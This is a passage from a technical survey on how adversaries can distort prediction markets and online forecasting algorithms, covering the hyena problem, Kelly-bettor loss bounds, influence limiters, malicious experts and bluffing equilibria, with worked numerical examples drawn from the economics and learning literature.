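Applying the auction to plans that take several days gives adversaries a new opening, known as the hyena problem. A strategy with a long-term plan needs to keep control until the plan earns its reward, so suppose it can buy a contract that entitles it to that reward. The auction then needs a rule for cases where another strategy wants the contract before then.

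Suppose the owner has to sell to anyone who offers more than the original price. On day 1, the agent can take an action that gives a reward on day 3 of 15 if a coin tossed on day 2 lands heads and 5 if it lands tails. The average reward is 10, more than any other action offers, and a sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the contract.

A "hyena" waits for the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the hyena offers slightly more than 10 and takes a contract worth 15. If it lands tails, the hyena offers nothing. The original bidder ends up with about 10 on heads and 5 on tails, which averages 7.5, so it will no longer bid more than 7.5 on day 1. If another action is worth 8, the agent takes that instead. The hyena discourages the agent from choosing the best action by taking the profit from good luck, even though it has no influence over the coin.

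Letting owners refuse to sell creates a different problem, because a strategy that starts out rich can buy long contracts cheaply and use the steady income from them to outbid newcomers forever.

Bids that depend on the coin toss would keep the hyena away, since the sensible bidder could ask for 15 after heads and 5 after tails. But bidders would then have to track many details that don't matter to their decisions. A separate prediction market could forecast those details, but if it were too closely tied to the auction, the problem of untaken actions might return.

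### Economic models of outcome manipulation

In all these cases, the manipulator influences the event through the price. Economists have also studied traders who change the event directly, such as employees who bet on whether their own project will finish on time.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model such a company. Traders start with different opinions about the project's chances, receive private information, and dislike risk. Each trader i can also spend effort to help or harm the project by an amount mᵢ, which is positive for help and negative for harm. For every trader,

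log-odds of success = log-odds of the trader's initial opinion + evidence from everyone's information + m₁ + m₂ + …

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Larger efforts cost increasingly more, and helping costs as much as harming. The model assumes that traders treat the price as beyond their control, so that it can isolate manipulation of the outcome. It also assumes that the price reveals the combined effect of everyone's information and efforts.

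In equilibrium, traders who bet on success help the project and those who bet on failure harm it. Their efforts partly cancel, so some is wasted. With two equally risk-averse traders, the net effect moves the project's chance of success towards 50 percent but never past it. The same effort changes a probability more when the probability is near 50 percent. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 turns 50 percent into 52.5 but 90 percent into only 90.9. If the price is around 30 percent, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50 percent than the pessimist's, so the optimist gains more from each unit of effort and works harder.

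The price in this model is still a sensible probability that reflects all the information and effort. But the company opened the market to learn its project's chances, and doing so also changed them. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the price to become biased under other assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk.

*Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) studies a case where traders vote on the outcome. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1, about something such as the quality of a course. Alice trades first, and Bob then trades with some known probability. Afterwards, each votes 0 or 1, and a share pays the average of the two votes. If Bob has not traded, he votes according to his signal; otherwise he votes to increase his profit, as Alice does.

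The price starts at 50 cents, and the market pays traders for moving it closer to the final outcome. If Bob is likely enough to trade, he and Alice in effect collude, without having to communicate:

1. Alice raises the price to 75 cents, which commits her to voting 1, because a higher outcome now earns her more.
2. If Bob also votes 1, the outcome is 1. He can move the price from 75 cents to a dollar and collect 0.25² = 0.0625, in units of the market's payment scale.
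3. If Bob votes 0, the outcome is 0.5. He can move the price down to 50 cents and collect the same amount.
4. In the equilibrium, Bob votes 1. If Alice had raised the price any further, he would have done better by voting 0.

These figures are for payments based on squared error, under which Alice gets 75 percent of the joint profit. If she thinks Bob's signal is more likely to be 0 than 1, she and Bob do the same in the other direction. The final price exactly matches the outcome, but Bob's signal has no effect on either.

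If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to allow for an honest vote that she cannot control. She then sets the price to the outcome she expects, and in many cases observers can work out her signal from it. But the price may be informative only if Bob almost never trades. For example, if Alice thinks there is a 25 percent chance that his signal is 0, he must stay out of the market with probability above about 95 percent.

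Voting is free in Chakraborty and Das's model. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) considers a market with several rounds in which two traders can take costly actions to influence the event.

The limit on an outsider's lifetime gains at MarketMaker's prices holds in every plausible world, so it applies even to a trader who decides which world is the real one, such as someone who changes a webcam image after betting on it. The limit does not deter a trader who wants the event to happen for reasons outside the market.

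## How much bad forecasters can cost in finite time

No program can compute a date by which a logical inductor will have corrected a given price, partly because nobody knows when a proof will appear. Forecasters of weather or football have an easier task because they learn each outcome before the next forecast is due. In settings like these, several results give an explicit limit on the damage bad forecasters can do by any given day. Most measure the damage by *regret*, which is how much worse a forecaster's total score is than its best adviser's.

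### A market of Kelly bettors

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study a market with one yes-or-no event per round. Every trader follows the Kelly criterion, sizing its bets to maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth. A trader that believes the event has probability p and sees a lower price m stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth. For example, at a price of 50 cents, a trader that believes the probability is 60 percent stakes a fifth of its wealth.

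Let wᵢ be trader i's share of all the wealth in the market, so that the shares add up to 1. Buy and sell orders balance when

price = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth. Trader i's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/price if the event happens and by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − price) if it doesn't. Traders become richer if they gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the market did, and so have more influence on the next price.

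Beygelzimer and colleagues score forecasts by log loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened loses ln(1/p), which is 0 for a correct certainty, 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 4.6 for a probability of 1 percent. If L is the market's total log loss so far and Lᵢ is trader i's, then multiplying the wealth factors together gives

trader i's share now = wᵢ · e^(L − Lᵢ),

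where wᵢ is now the starting share. No share can exceed 1, so

L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ).

The theorem assumes nothing about the outcomes or the other traders' forecasts, so an adversary may choose both.

Suppose adversaries start with 99 percent of the wealth and one honest bettor starts with the other 1 percent. The market's total log loss exceeds the honest bettor's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however long they trade. In the rounds below, the honest bettor always gives the event a 90 percent chance, the adversaries always give it 10 percent, and it happens every time.

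| Round | Honest share before the round | Price | Market's total excess loss after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10.8 cents | 2.12 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 16.7 cents | 3.81 |
| 3 | 45% | 46.0 cents | 4.48 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 80.4 cents | 4.59 |
| 5 | 98.5% | 88.8 cents | 4.60 |

Each round multiplies the ratio of honest to adversarial wealth by nine, so the honest share passes 85 percent after three rounds. If the adversaries had forecast 0 percent in the first round, the price would have been 0.9 cents and they would have lost everything, so all the damage would have come in that round. If they forecast 80 percent, they can distort the price for longer, because the honest bettor needs 39 rounds to own half the wealth, but the price is never more than ten cents below the honest forecast.

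The figure of 4.6 is a net total, so adversaries can forecast well at first and later cause a larger loss in one day. Suppose they know more than the honest bettor and forecast so well that its share falls from 1 percent to a millionth. The market's total log loss is then 9.2 lower than the honest bettor's. The adversaries can now make one deliberately false forecast that pushes the price close to zero for an event that happens. This adds 13.8 to the market's loss relative to the honest bettor's, leaving the market 4.6 behind over the whole period.

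### New money, cautious bettors and slow learners

The bound also holds for adversaries who ignore the Kelly criterion. Suppose a bettor cannot lose more than it owns, and its wealth is multiplied by r if the event happens and by s if it doesn't. At a price of m, every bet satisfies m·r + (1 − m)·s = 1. A Kelly bettor with belief m·r would get the same two factors, so the formulas for the price and the shares still hold.

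If adversaries keep bringing in new money, the same calculation in dollars gives

excess loss ≤ ln(all money ever brought in ÷ honest bettor's starting money).

Doubling the total adds only 0.69 to the limit. As with logical inductors, adversaries need exponentially growing sums to keep doing damage at a steady rate.

Honest bettors protect the market less if they bet cautiously. Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, because full Kelly betting makes their wealth swing widely. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a bettor acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is λ times its own belief plus (1 − λ) times the market price. Because the logarithm is concave, the limit on the market's excess loss rises from ln(1/w) to ln(1/w)/λ. For an honest bettor who has 1 percent of the wealth and stakes half the Kelly amount, the limit is 9.2 instead of 4.6. In a simulation with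 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile and depended mostly on recent outcomes, whereas with full Kelly bettors it closely followed the event's frequency over the whole history.

The bound compares the market with the honest bettor's actual forecasts, including any mistakes it made while learning. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos prove that a learner in an asset market keeps a lasting share of the wealth if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. This condition is demanding because small differences in loss add up. The formula for wealth shares implies that a trader whose total log loss over T rounds exceeds a rival's by half of ln T becomes a thousand times poorer relative to that rival over a million rounds, even though their average losses per round are almost identical.

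A manipulator who starts with a better model can therefore drive a slow but honest learner out of the market. Easley and colleagues show that a trader using Bayes' rule on a finite list of models, one of them correct, drives out learners whose regret grows only logarithmically. But if the correct model is missing from the list, a learner whose average regret goes to zero drives out the Bayesian trader.

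### Attackers with many false identities

An adversary in the Kelly market needs money to gain influence, but one person can open a thousand accounts on a website where they are free. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a defence for sites that recommend films or articles based on users' ratings. Manipulating such sites was already a business, and Resnick and Sami mention a side market in which people paid to have articles rated highly on the news site Digg.

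Their algorithm, the *influence limiter*, dates from 2007. It keeps an account of each rater's effect on the predictions for a particular user:

1. Ratings of an item arrive one at a time, and each one moves the prediction of how much the user will like it.
2. When the user rates the item, the algorithm credits each rater with the error it removed or charges it for the error it added.
3. On the next item, the algorithm scales down each rater's influence so that the most harm it could do is its accumulated credit plus a small allowance of c/n.

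For example, let c = 1 and n = 1,000, and measure error as the squared difference between prediction and rating. A rater with a credit of 0.3 wants to move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. If the user hates the item and rates it 0, that move would raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81. The increase of 0.56 is more than the rater's limit of 0.301, so the algorithm moves the prediction only to about 0.74. If the user loves the item and rates it 1, the rater's credit rises to about 0.48, and it can move the next prediction further.

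Each account can do at most c/n of net harm, so an attacker with n accounts can do at most c of net harm in total. This holds even if nearly all the raters are fake. A rater who wants to maximize their influence also does best by rating honestly.

To get this protection, the algorithm ignores some of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information it discards from each honest rater, over all items, is at most of order log(n/c). For example, if a good rater's influence limit doubled with every item, a newcomer who started at a millionth of full influence would need about 20 items to reach full influence. Protecting against a thousand times as many false accounts would take only about ten more items.

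They also prove that any algorithm with the same protection must discard information of order log(n/c) in the worst case. An attacker's accounts can rate at random, and the algorithm needs many ratings to tell a lucky guesser from someone who knows the user's taste. Until it has them, it must limit the influence of both. If the number of false accounts is unlimited, a robust system must ignore all raters.

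The Kelly market has a similar logarithmic bound. If one honest bettor and n false ones start with equal wealth, the excess loss is at most ln(n + 1), or about 13.8 for a million false bettors. The influence limiter instead keeps the attacker's harm below c, but as a result it learns more slowly from honest raters.

The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. An attacker might submit a rating that does little harm by itself but causes the system to misinterpret later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious threat for recommender systems than for markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out how it will respond.

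### An adviser who mixes truth with lies

Many forecasting systems use a simpler method called *multiplicative weights*. The forecaster gives each adviser a weight, predicts the weighted average of their predictions, and multiplies an adviser's weight by a factor below 1 whenever that adviser is wrong. A smaller factor means a higher learning rate.

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) study how well the multiplicative weights algorithm withstands a malicious adviser who knows each outcome in advance, in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*. They adopt a model from *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020). Two advisers predict 0 or 1 in each round. The honest one is right with probability μ, independently in each round. The malicious one chooses whether to reveal the outcome or lie. The forecaster's loss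 is the distance between its prediction and the outcome, so it would lose an average of 1 − μ per round by following only the honest adviser.

If the malicious adviser has to plan all its lies before the first round, it cannot raise the long-run average loss above 1 − μ. But if it can react to what has happened so far, Bayraktar and colleagues prove that it can push the average above 1 − μ, though never above 1 − μ².

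The proof uses a simple strategy. Suppose the honest adviser is right 90 percent of the time and each adviser starts with half the weight. After each error, the forecaster halves the weight of the adviser who made it, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

- **When the malicious adviser has half the weight, it lies.** If the honest adviser is right, the forecaster loses 0.5 and the malicious adviser's weight falls to one third. If both are wrong, the forecaster loses 1 and the weights stay the same.
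- **When the malicious adviser has a third of the weight, it tells the truth.** If the honest adviser is right too, the forecaster loses nothing. If the honest adviser is wrong, the forecaster loses two thirds and the malicious adviser's weight returns to one half.

In the long run, the malicious adviser has half the weight in a tenth of the rounds and a third of it in the rest. The average loss is

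0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.0667 = 0.115.

The forecaster loses about 115 in every 1,000 rounds, compared with 100 if it had followed only the honest adviser. The malicious adviser regains its reputation when the honest one makes mistakes, then uses that reputation to mislead the forecaster again, and it can repeat this forever.

This seems to contradict the well-known result that multiplicative weights has an average regret that goes to zero. But that result requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and here the rate is fixed. If each error multiplies an adviser's weight by 1 − η, the standard guarantee for K advisers, which Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) restate in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, is

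forecaster's total loss ≤ (1 + η) · best adviser's total loss + ln(K)/η.

In the example, η = 0.5 and K = 2. If the honest adviser loses 100 over 1,000 rounds, the forecaster can lose up to about 151, so a loss of 115 is within the limit. The standard guarantee is often stronger than the new upper bound. It limits the long-run average loss to (1 − μ)(1 + η), while the new bound is 1 − μ², which equals (1 − μ)(1 + μ). The standard limit is therefore lower whenever η is smaller than μ, and here it is 0.15 instead of 0.19.

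Bayraktar and colleagues also show how to defeat the malicious adviser. If the learning rate in round t is √(8 ln 2/t), the long-run average loss returns to 1 − μ, and the forecaster's total excess loss over N rounds is at most about 1.18·√N + 0.3. Over 1,000 rounds this bound is 37.5, more than the 15 that the malicious adviser gains at the fixed rate in the example, so the guarantee is of little use in a short contest. The bound falls below the fixed-rate excess loss after about 6,200 rounds. Over a million rounds, the excess is at most about 1,180, compared with 15,000 at the fixed rate.

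In a Kelly market, the same two advisers with equal starting wealth could add at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the total log loss, however long they continued. The honest one would have to say 90 percent rather than claim certainty, or its first mistake would bankrupt it. The results differ because the two settings measure loss differently. Under log loss, the average of two conflicting forecasts always has a lower loss than the average of their two losses, and this advantage offsets the loss from learning whom to trust. The same is true of squared error, for which a suitable version of multiplicative weights has a regret of order ln K regardless of the number of rounds, as Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) note in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*. Averaging has no such advantage under absolute error, which Bayraktar and colleagues use.

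### Advisers who exaggerate to gain influence

An adviser may also misreport without wanting the forecast to be wrong. The website FiveThirtyEight publicly rated pollsters and gave more weight to those with better records, so a pollster had reason to care about its rating as well as its accuracy.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers study advisers who want as much weight as possible. If the forecaster reduces an adviser's weight in proportion to its absolute error, and the adviser believes an event has a 49 percent chance, then its expected weight depends on its report p through the term (2 × 0.49 − 1)·p. This term falls as p rises, so the adviser does best by reporting 0. If a second adviser is certain that the event will happen, the two beliefs average about 75 percent, but the forecaster receives reports of 0 and 1.

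The remedy is to score advisers with a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, under which an adviser expects its best score by reporting its true belief. If the forecaster's goal is a low squared error, it can use that rule to update the weights, and the advisers have no reason to lie. But if its goal is a low absolute error, the rule that keeps advisers honest does not match that goal.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers calculate how much loss this mismatch can cause. With honest advisers, a method that always picks one side loses at most about twice as much as the best adviser in the long run, and a method that randomizes can match the best adviser. When the advisers want influence, the standard method without randomization can lose at least four times as much as the best adviser. Their best truthful replacement loses at most about 3.4 times as much (2 + √2), and a randomized version loses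 at most 2.62 times as much. They also prove that, under mild technical conditions, no method of this kind has average regret that goes to zero, whether or not it keeps the advisers honest.

Freeman and colleagues argue that advisers care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everybody's weight gives nobody more influence. Under multiplicative weights, advisers can then gain by lying, even with squared error. Suppose there are ten advisers with equal weights and the learning rate is one half. Nine say the event is impossible, while the tenth believes it has a 50 percent chance. If the event happens, the other nine lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the tenth keeps gives it a larger share than if it doesn't. The tenth therefore does best by reporting about 62 percent, though this raises its expected share only from 12.57 to 12.66 percent.

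To remove this incentive, Freeman and colleagues treat the weights as money that the advisers bet against one another. Their rule is

new share = old share × [1 − η·(adviser's loss − weighted average loss)].

The new shares add up to 1, so the forecaster never needs to rescale them. Each adviser's new share falls linearly as its loss rises, so reporting honestly is the best way for an adviser to increase its share. With a suitable learning rate, the regret over T rounds with K advisers is at most 2√(T ln K), or about 96 for ten advisers and 1,000 rounds.

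The truthful rule was tested on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest, in which 302 people forecast all 267 games of the 2018–2019 season. On groups drawn from these forecasters, the rule performed almost identically to multiplicative weights, but worse than the best method for squared error. Every method used the same forecasts, so the test did not measure any benefit from forecasters becoming more honest.

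Under this rule, honesty is always the best strategy only for advisers who care solely about their share in the next round. An adviser who looks further ahead can sometimes gain by lying, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are negligible. They proposed another method that removes this incentive, but could not prove that its average regret goes to zero.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) solved this problem in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. Before each new forecast, their method holds a fresh lottery for every past round. Each lottery picks one of the N advisers at random and gives that adviser a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, where the loss is the adviser's loss in that round and lies between 0 and 1. The adviser with the fewest points then makes the forecast. A better report in any round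 lowers the chance of a penalty point in every later set of lotteries, so advisers who care about any future round do best by reporting honestly. The proof assumes that each adviser regards the rounds as independent.

The regret is of order √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with √(T ln N) for the simpler truthful rule. With 1,000 advisers, √N is about 12 times as large as √(ln N). Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful method can do much better against advisers who plan ahead, but they have not proved it.

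Learning is slower still if the forecaster sees only the report of the adviser it chooses. Freeman and colleagues' method for this case has regret of order T^(2/3), and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) shows that no choice of its settings can improve on that order in the worst case. Komiyama and colleagues obtain the same dependence on T for advisers who plan ahead. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

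None of these rules makes a manipulator honest, because they reward honesty with influence, which a manipulator will give up to cause a wrong forecast on a day that matters to it. The regret guarantees still limit how much worse the forecaster does than the best adviser, but that limit is of little use if the best adviser is also lying.

### What changes for mathematical sentences

All these methods update on each outcome before making the next forecast, and delays raise their limits on excess loss, as they do for logical inductors. If every event took 30 days to settle, an operator could run 30 Kelly markets in rotation, each with its own record of wealth. An honest bettor with 1 percent of the wealth in each would limit the total excess loss to 30 × ln 100, or about 138, instead of 4.6. Mathematical proofs have no fixed delay, and a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute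 never receives a score.

The guarantees also compare the forecaster only with advisers on its list, which can be infinite. If adviser k starts with a share of 2^(−k), the Kelly bound gives an excess loss of at most k·ln 2, which is about 69 for the hundredth adviser and 693 for the thousandth. TradingFirm weights its traders in much the same way, and these weights account for most of the bound on total distortion in a logical inductor. But someone who uses the forecasts generally does not know where the first good adviser appears, so cannot tell which bound applies.

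Finally, the regret bounds depend on a fixed scoring rule. The choice of rule matters even for ordinary events, as Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) show in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* In one of their examples, a market prices three outcomes at 80, 10 and 10 cents, a forecaster gives them 64, 32 and 4 percent, and the true probabilities are 10, 10 and 80 percent. Both are badly wrong. The forecaster is slightly closer by squared error, but if it bets by the Kelly criterion, it loses an average of 28 cents per dollar spent. The market's prices are the better forecast by log loss, the measure that Kelly betting rewards.

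Gu and colleagues prove that every proper scoring rule has a matching betting strategy. A forecaster who beats the market by that rule can expect to profit from the strategy if its orders do not move the price too much. For squared error, the forecaster trades each outcome in proportion to the difference between forecast and price, which makes a profit on average in the example.

A trader in a logical inductor does not have to make forecasts. For example, it can profit from inconsistent prices for φ and "not φ" without predicting which is true. No scoring rule could rate this trader, because the trader never states a probability, and a system that gave influence only for accurate forecasts would exclude it.

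## Manipulators facing traders who expect them

The limits on distortion described so far hold whatever the other traders believe. Traders who know that a manipulator may be present can discount suspicious orders, and they can spend money investigating the truth because they expect to win that money back from the manipulator. But a manipulator who knows this can adapt. Economists study such situations by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which every trader does the best it can given what the others do and has correct beliefs about how they behave.

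Hanson and Oprea argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average in equilibrium. In other models, traders profit from misleading each other, and prices become less informative as a result. The results differ largely because of who holds the information. Hanson and Oprea's manipulator only wants to move the price, whereas the deceivers in the other models usually have information that accurate prices depend on.

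### Kyle's model of informed trading

Hanson and Oprea start from a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. The version below has a single informed trader, and its algebra and numbers are a simplified illustration, not Hanson and Oprea's derivation.

Suppose a share's true value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 cents and a standard deviation of 10 cents. There are three kinds of participant:

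- An informed trader knows the true value v.
- Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Their total order is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 300 shares.
- Market makers see only the total order, and competition forces them to set the price equal to the share's expected value given that total.

The informed trader wants to buy when v is above 50 cents, but its own order raises the price. If each share ordered moves the price by λ cents, its best order is (v − 50)/(2λ) shares. The market makers choose λ knowing this, and in equilibrium

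λ = (standard deviation of the value) / (2 × standard deviation of the noise).

Here λ is 10/600, so it takes 60 shares to move the price a cent. The informed trader buys 30 shares for every cent the share is underpriced and makes an average profit of $15, all from the noise traders. On average, the price moves halfway from 50 cents to the true value.

### Why the expected target drops out of the price

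Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price to be close to some target t. It maximizes

trading profit − k·(price − t)²,

where k measures how much it cares. The other traders don't know t. They know only its average, τ, and how widely it varies.

Suppose the manipulator has no information about v and the market makers expect it to order m̄ shares. They subtract m̄ from the total order before they set the price, so a manipulator who orders m shares expects a price of 50 + λ(m − m̄). It also expects to lose λm(m − m̄) on its trades. Its best order then satisfies

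2m − m̄ + 2kλ(m − m̄) = 2k(t − 50).

Averaging both sides over all possible targets gives m̄ = 2k(τ − 50). Subtracting this average from the equation gives

m − m̄ = k(t − τ)/(1 + kλ).

The price depends only on m − m̄, which depends only on how far the target is from what the other traders expected. If they expect the manipulator to aim ten cents too high, they discount its purchases, and the average price is the same as if they expected it to aim ten cents too low.

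For example, let k be 66.7, so that missing the target by one cent is as bad for the manipulator as losing about 67 cents. If the average target is 60 cents, the manipulator buys 1,333 shares on average and gains nothing from them. If it ordered nothing, however, the market makers would treat the missing purchases as a sale of 1,333 shares, and the price would fall by about 13 cents.

### Why an unpredictable target rewards information

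The unpredictable part of the manipulator's order acts like extra noise. If the target has a standard deviation of 10 cents, this part has a standard deviation of 400 shares. Including the noise traders' 300 brings the total standard deviation to 500 shares, because the variances add. It now takes 100 shares instead of 60 to move the price by a cent, so the informed trader can trade more heavily without revealing more of what it knows. It buys 50 shares per cent of mispricing and earns $25 on average instead of $15. The manipulator pays $16 of this, and the noise traders pay $9, down from $15.

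The manipulator leaves the price's accuracy unchanged, because the larger informed order exactly offsets the extra noise. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 7.1 cents either way. Accuracy improves when the manipulator's presence leads more people to become informed.

Suppose learning the true value costs a trader $20, and the market makers can see whether anyone has paid for it. Without the manipulator, trading on the information earns only $15, so nobody buys it and the price stays at 50 cents, with a typical error of 10 cents. The manipulator's presence raises the earnings to $25, so the trader buys the information and the typical error falls to 7.1 cents.

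*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, applies this argument to proposed markets on climate change. A journalist had objected that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in these markets to undercut clean energy laws. The post grants that once a manipulator has decided to buy, its purchase raises the price. But it argues that, averaged over everything a manipulator might want, the possibility of its presence attracts informed traders and makes the price more accurate.

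### What the result requires

The informed trader needs enough money to increase its orders. If it could afford only the original 30 shares for each cent, the manipulator's noise would raise the typical error from 7.1 cents to about 8.6 cents.

The other traders also need to be right, on average, about the manipulator's target. If the target is always 60 cents but they expect an average of 50, the manipulator buys 400 more shares than they expect and raises the price by 4 cents. Traders would probably notice their error over many markets, but they may not get the chance if the manipulator acts only once, in an unfamiliar market. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, similarly object that Hanson and Oprea assume everyone knows the mean and variance of the target, so it is not very surprising that traders can cancel out the mean. They add that the result concerns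 average accuracy and does not cover markets run by an automated market maker.

Finally, someone must be able to obtain more information in response to the higher reward. An earlier version of the model, in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), explicitly allows traders to put effort into gathering it. If a few insiders already have all the relevant facts, a manipulator may only add noise.

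A reader of the Overcoming Bias post wondered how an insider with genuine but unverifiable information could move the price if a manipulator couldn't. In the model, the market makers don't distinguish between them, and each share the insider buys moves the price less than before. But only the insider's orders follow the true value, so the insider can afford to buy more.

### When it pays to bluff an automated market maker

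Hanson and Oprea's informed trader always trades in the direction of its information. But a trader who can trade again later may prefer to *bluff*, betting against its own information to mislead the others and then profiting from their mistakes.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, study bluffing in a market run by Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule*. Any trader may change the market's probability for an event from p to q. With a payment scale of $100, the trader then receives

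100·ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens, or 100·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't,

and pays the market maker if the result is negative. A sponsor covers the market maker's losses, which cannot exceed a fixed amount. Someone who trades only once does best by moving the probability to what they really believe.

Whether honesty pays in a market with repeated trading depends on how the traders' information is related. Suppose the question is whether a factory made a batch of products from good materials, and each customer knows whether their own product broke. The quality of the materials affects every product, so the customers' observations overlap, and each is worth less once the others are public. Chen and colleagues prove that betting honestly at the first opportunity is then the only equilibrium, provided that the observations are independent given the true answer and each tells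 its owner something distinct.

By contrast, suppose traders are betting on who will win an election, and each knows only their own vote. The votes are independent, and together they determine the result. This information is worth more when combined, so a trader would rather see the others' information before revealing their own. Chen and colleagues prove that honest betting is then generally not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once.

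In the proof for two traders, Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice's last trade reveals everything the two of them know, so their combined average profit is the same whatever she does first. Her best first move is therefore the one that minimizes Bob's average profit. She does this by trading truthfully when their information overlaps and by revealing nothing when their information is independent.

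### A bluff with two coins

Chen and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob each toss a coin and see only their own result. The market is about whether both coins landed heads. With fair coins, the probability starts at 25 percent.

An honest Alice moves the probability to 50 percent if she has heads and to zero if she has tails. If Bob trusted her, he would move the probability from 50 to 100 percent when he also had heads. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, because Alice could make unlimited profits by pretending to have heads when she has tails, leaving Bob certain of something false.

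Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for a restricted game in which Alice may only be honest or act as if she had heads. With fair coins, she bluffs in a third of the cases where she has tails. One such bluff goes as follows:

1. Alice has tails but moves the probability from 25 to 50 percent. The event cannot happen, so she loses 100·ln(0.75/0.5), or about $41.
2. Bob has heads. He knows that Alice sometimes bluffs, so he moves the probability only to 75 percent.
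3. Alice moves the probability from 75 percent to zero and gains 100·ln(1/0.25), or about $139. Her total profit is $98.

If Bob has tails, he moves the probability to zero himself, and Alice loses $41. Since she gains $98 half the time and loses $41 the other half, she averages about $29. She would earn the same for certain by honestly moving the probability from 25 percent to zero. This equality keeps the equilibrium stable. If Alice bluffed less often, Bob would trust her more and bluffing would pay better than honesty, while if she bluffed more often, he would trust her less and bluffing would pay worse.

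The average profits depend on Alice's first move:

| Alice's first move | Alice's average profit | Bob's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | $21.58 | $34.66 |
| Bluffs a third of the time with tails | $28.77 | $27.47 |
| Leaves the price alone | $34.66 | $21.58 |

The restricted game excludes the last option. If Alice were free to wait and Bob learned nothing from her silence, she would earn more by hiding her information than by lying about it.

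In this equilibrium, Alice's bluffing reduces the market's information but does not bias Bob's forecast. When he moves the probability to 75 percent, both coins are heads three times out of four. If Alice were always honest, he would know for certain whether both were heads. Alice's first price is less reliable. When she moves the probability to 50 percent, the true chance is only 37.5 percent, because some of those moves are bluffs.

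Alice's last move always corrects the price, but a market without a fixed last round may take much longer to correct it. Chen and colleagues prove that when traders have independent information, no equilibrium of such a market reveals all of that information in a finite number of trades.

Their remedy is to reduce the payments for later trades, so that a trader gains less by returning to correct its own lie. In the coin example, if the market maker paid only half as much for Alice's last trade, she would bluff with tails one time in 15 instead of one in three. Chen and colleagues prove that with this discounting, prices in a two-trader market approach the fully informed forecast exponentially fast. The drawback is that an honest trader who learns something late also earns less.

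### Insiders who trade in the wrong direction

Bluffing also occurs without a sponsored market maker if there are noise traders who lose money. In *Informed Manipulation*, Chakraborty and Yilmaz (2004) consider a trader who deals repeatedly with market makers who don't know whether the trader is informed. The market makers set each price to the asset's expected value given the trades so far.

In their example, the asset has a 25 percent chance of being worth a dollar and is otherwise worth nothing. The trader buys or sells one share in each of three rounds. There is a 90 percent chance that the trader knows the asset's value. Otherwise, it is a noise trader and acts at random.

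Suppose the market makers expect an informed trader to be straightforward. A trader who knows that the asset is worth a dollar can then buy three shares for 86.4, 92.5 and 96.1 cents, for a total profit of 25 cents. But it can do better:

1. It sells a share for 1.7 cents and loses about 98 cents.
2. It buys in the second round. The market makers conclude that it must be a noise trader, because an informed trader would never both sell and buy.
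3. They therefore charge only 25 cents a share, their original estimate, in the second and third rounds. The trader gains $1.50 on these two shares and ends up 52 cents ahead.

In equilibrium, the market makers allow for this trick and charge 34.7 and 42.1 cents after an initial sale. An informed trader with good news then uses the trick only about 1.6 percent of the time, and earns 1.4 percent more than if it always traded straightforwardly. A trader with bad news never bluffs in this example, but its profit still rises by 16 percent because a sale is now weaker evidence that the asset is worthless. Both gains come from the noise traders' losses.

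Chakraborty and Yilmaz prove that if there are enough rounds before the truth is revealed, every equilibrium involves some trading in the wrong direction. A single misleading trade costs at most a dollar, but the better prices it creates can last for the rest of the game. They report that the result also holds for two informed traders with identical information, even though either might reveal that information before the other had recovered its losses.

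### Paying to be believed

Like Hanson and Oprea's manipulator, a trader may care about the final price for outside reasons, but it may also have useful information of its own. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a health agency that uses a prediction market to decide how much flu vaccine to buy. A vaccine maker may know something about the coming season, but it profits from a high forecast whether or not the forecast is accurate.

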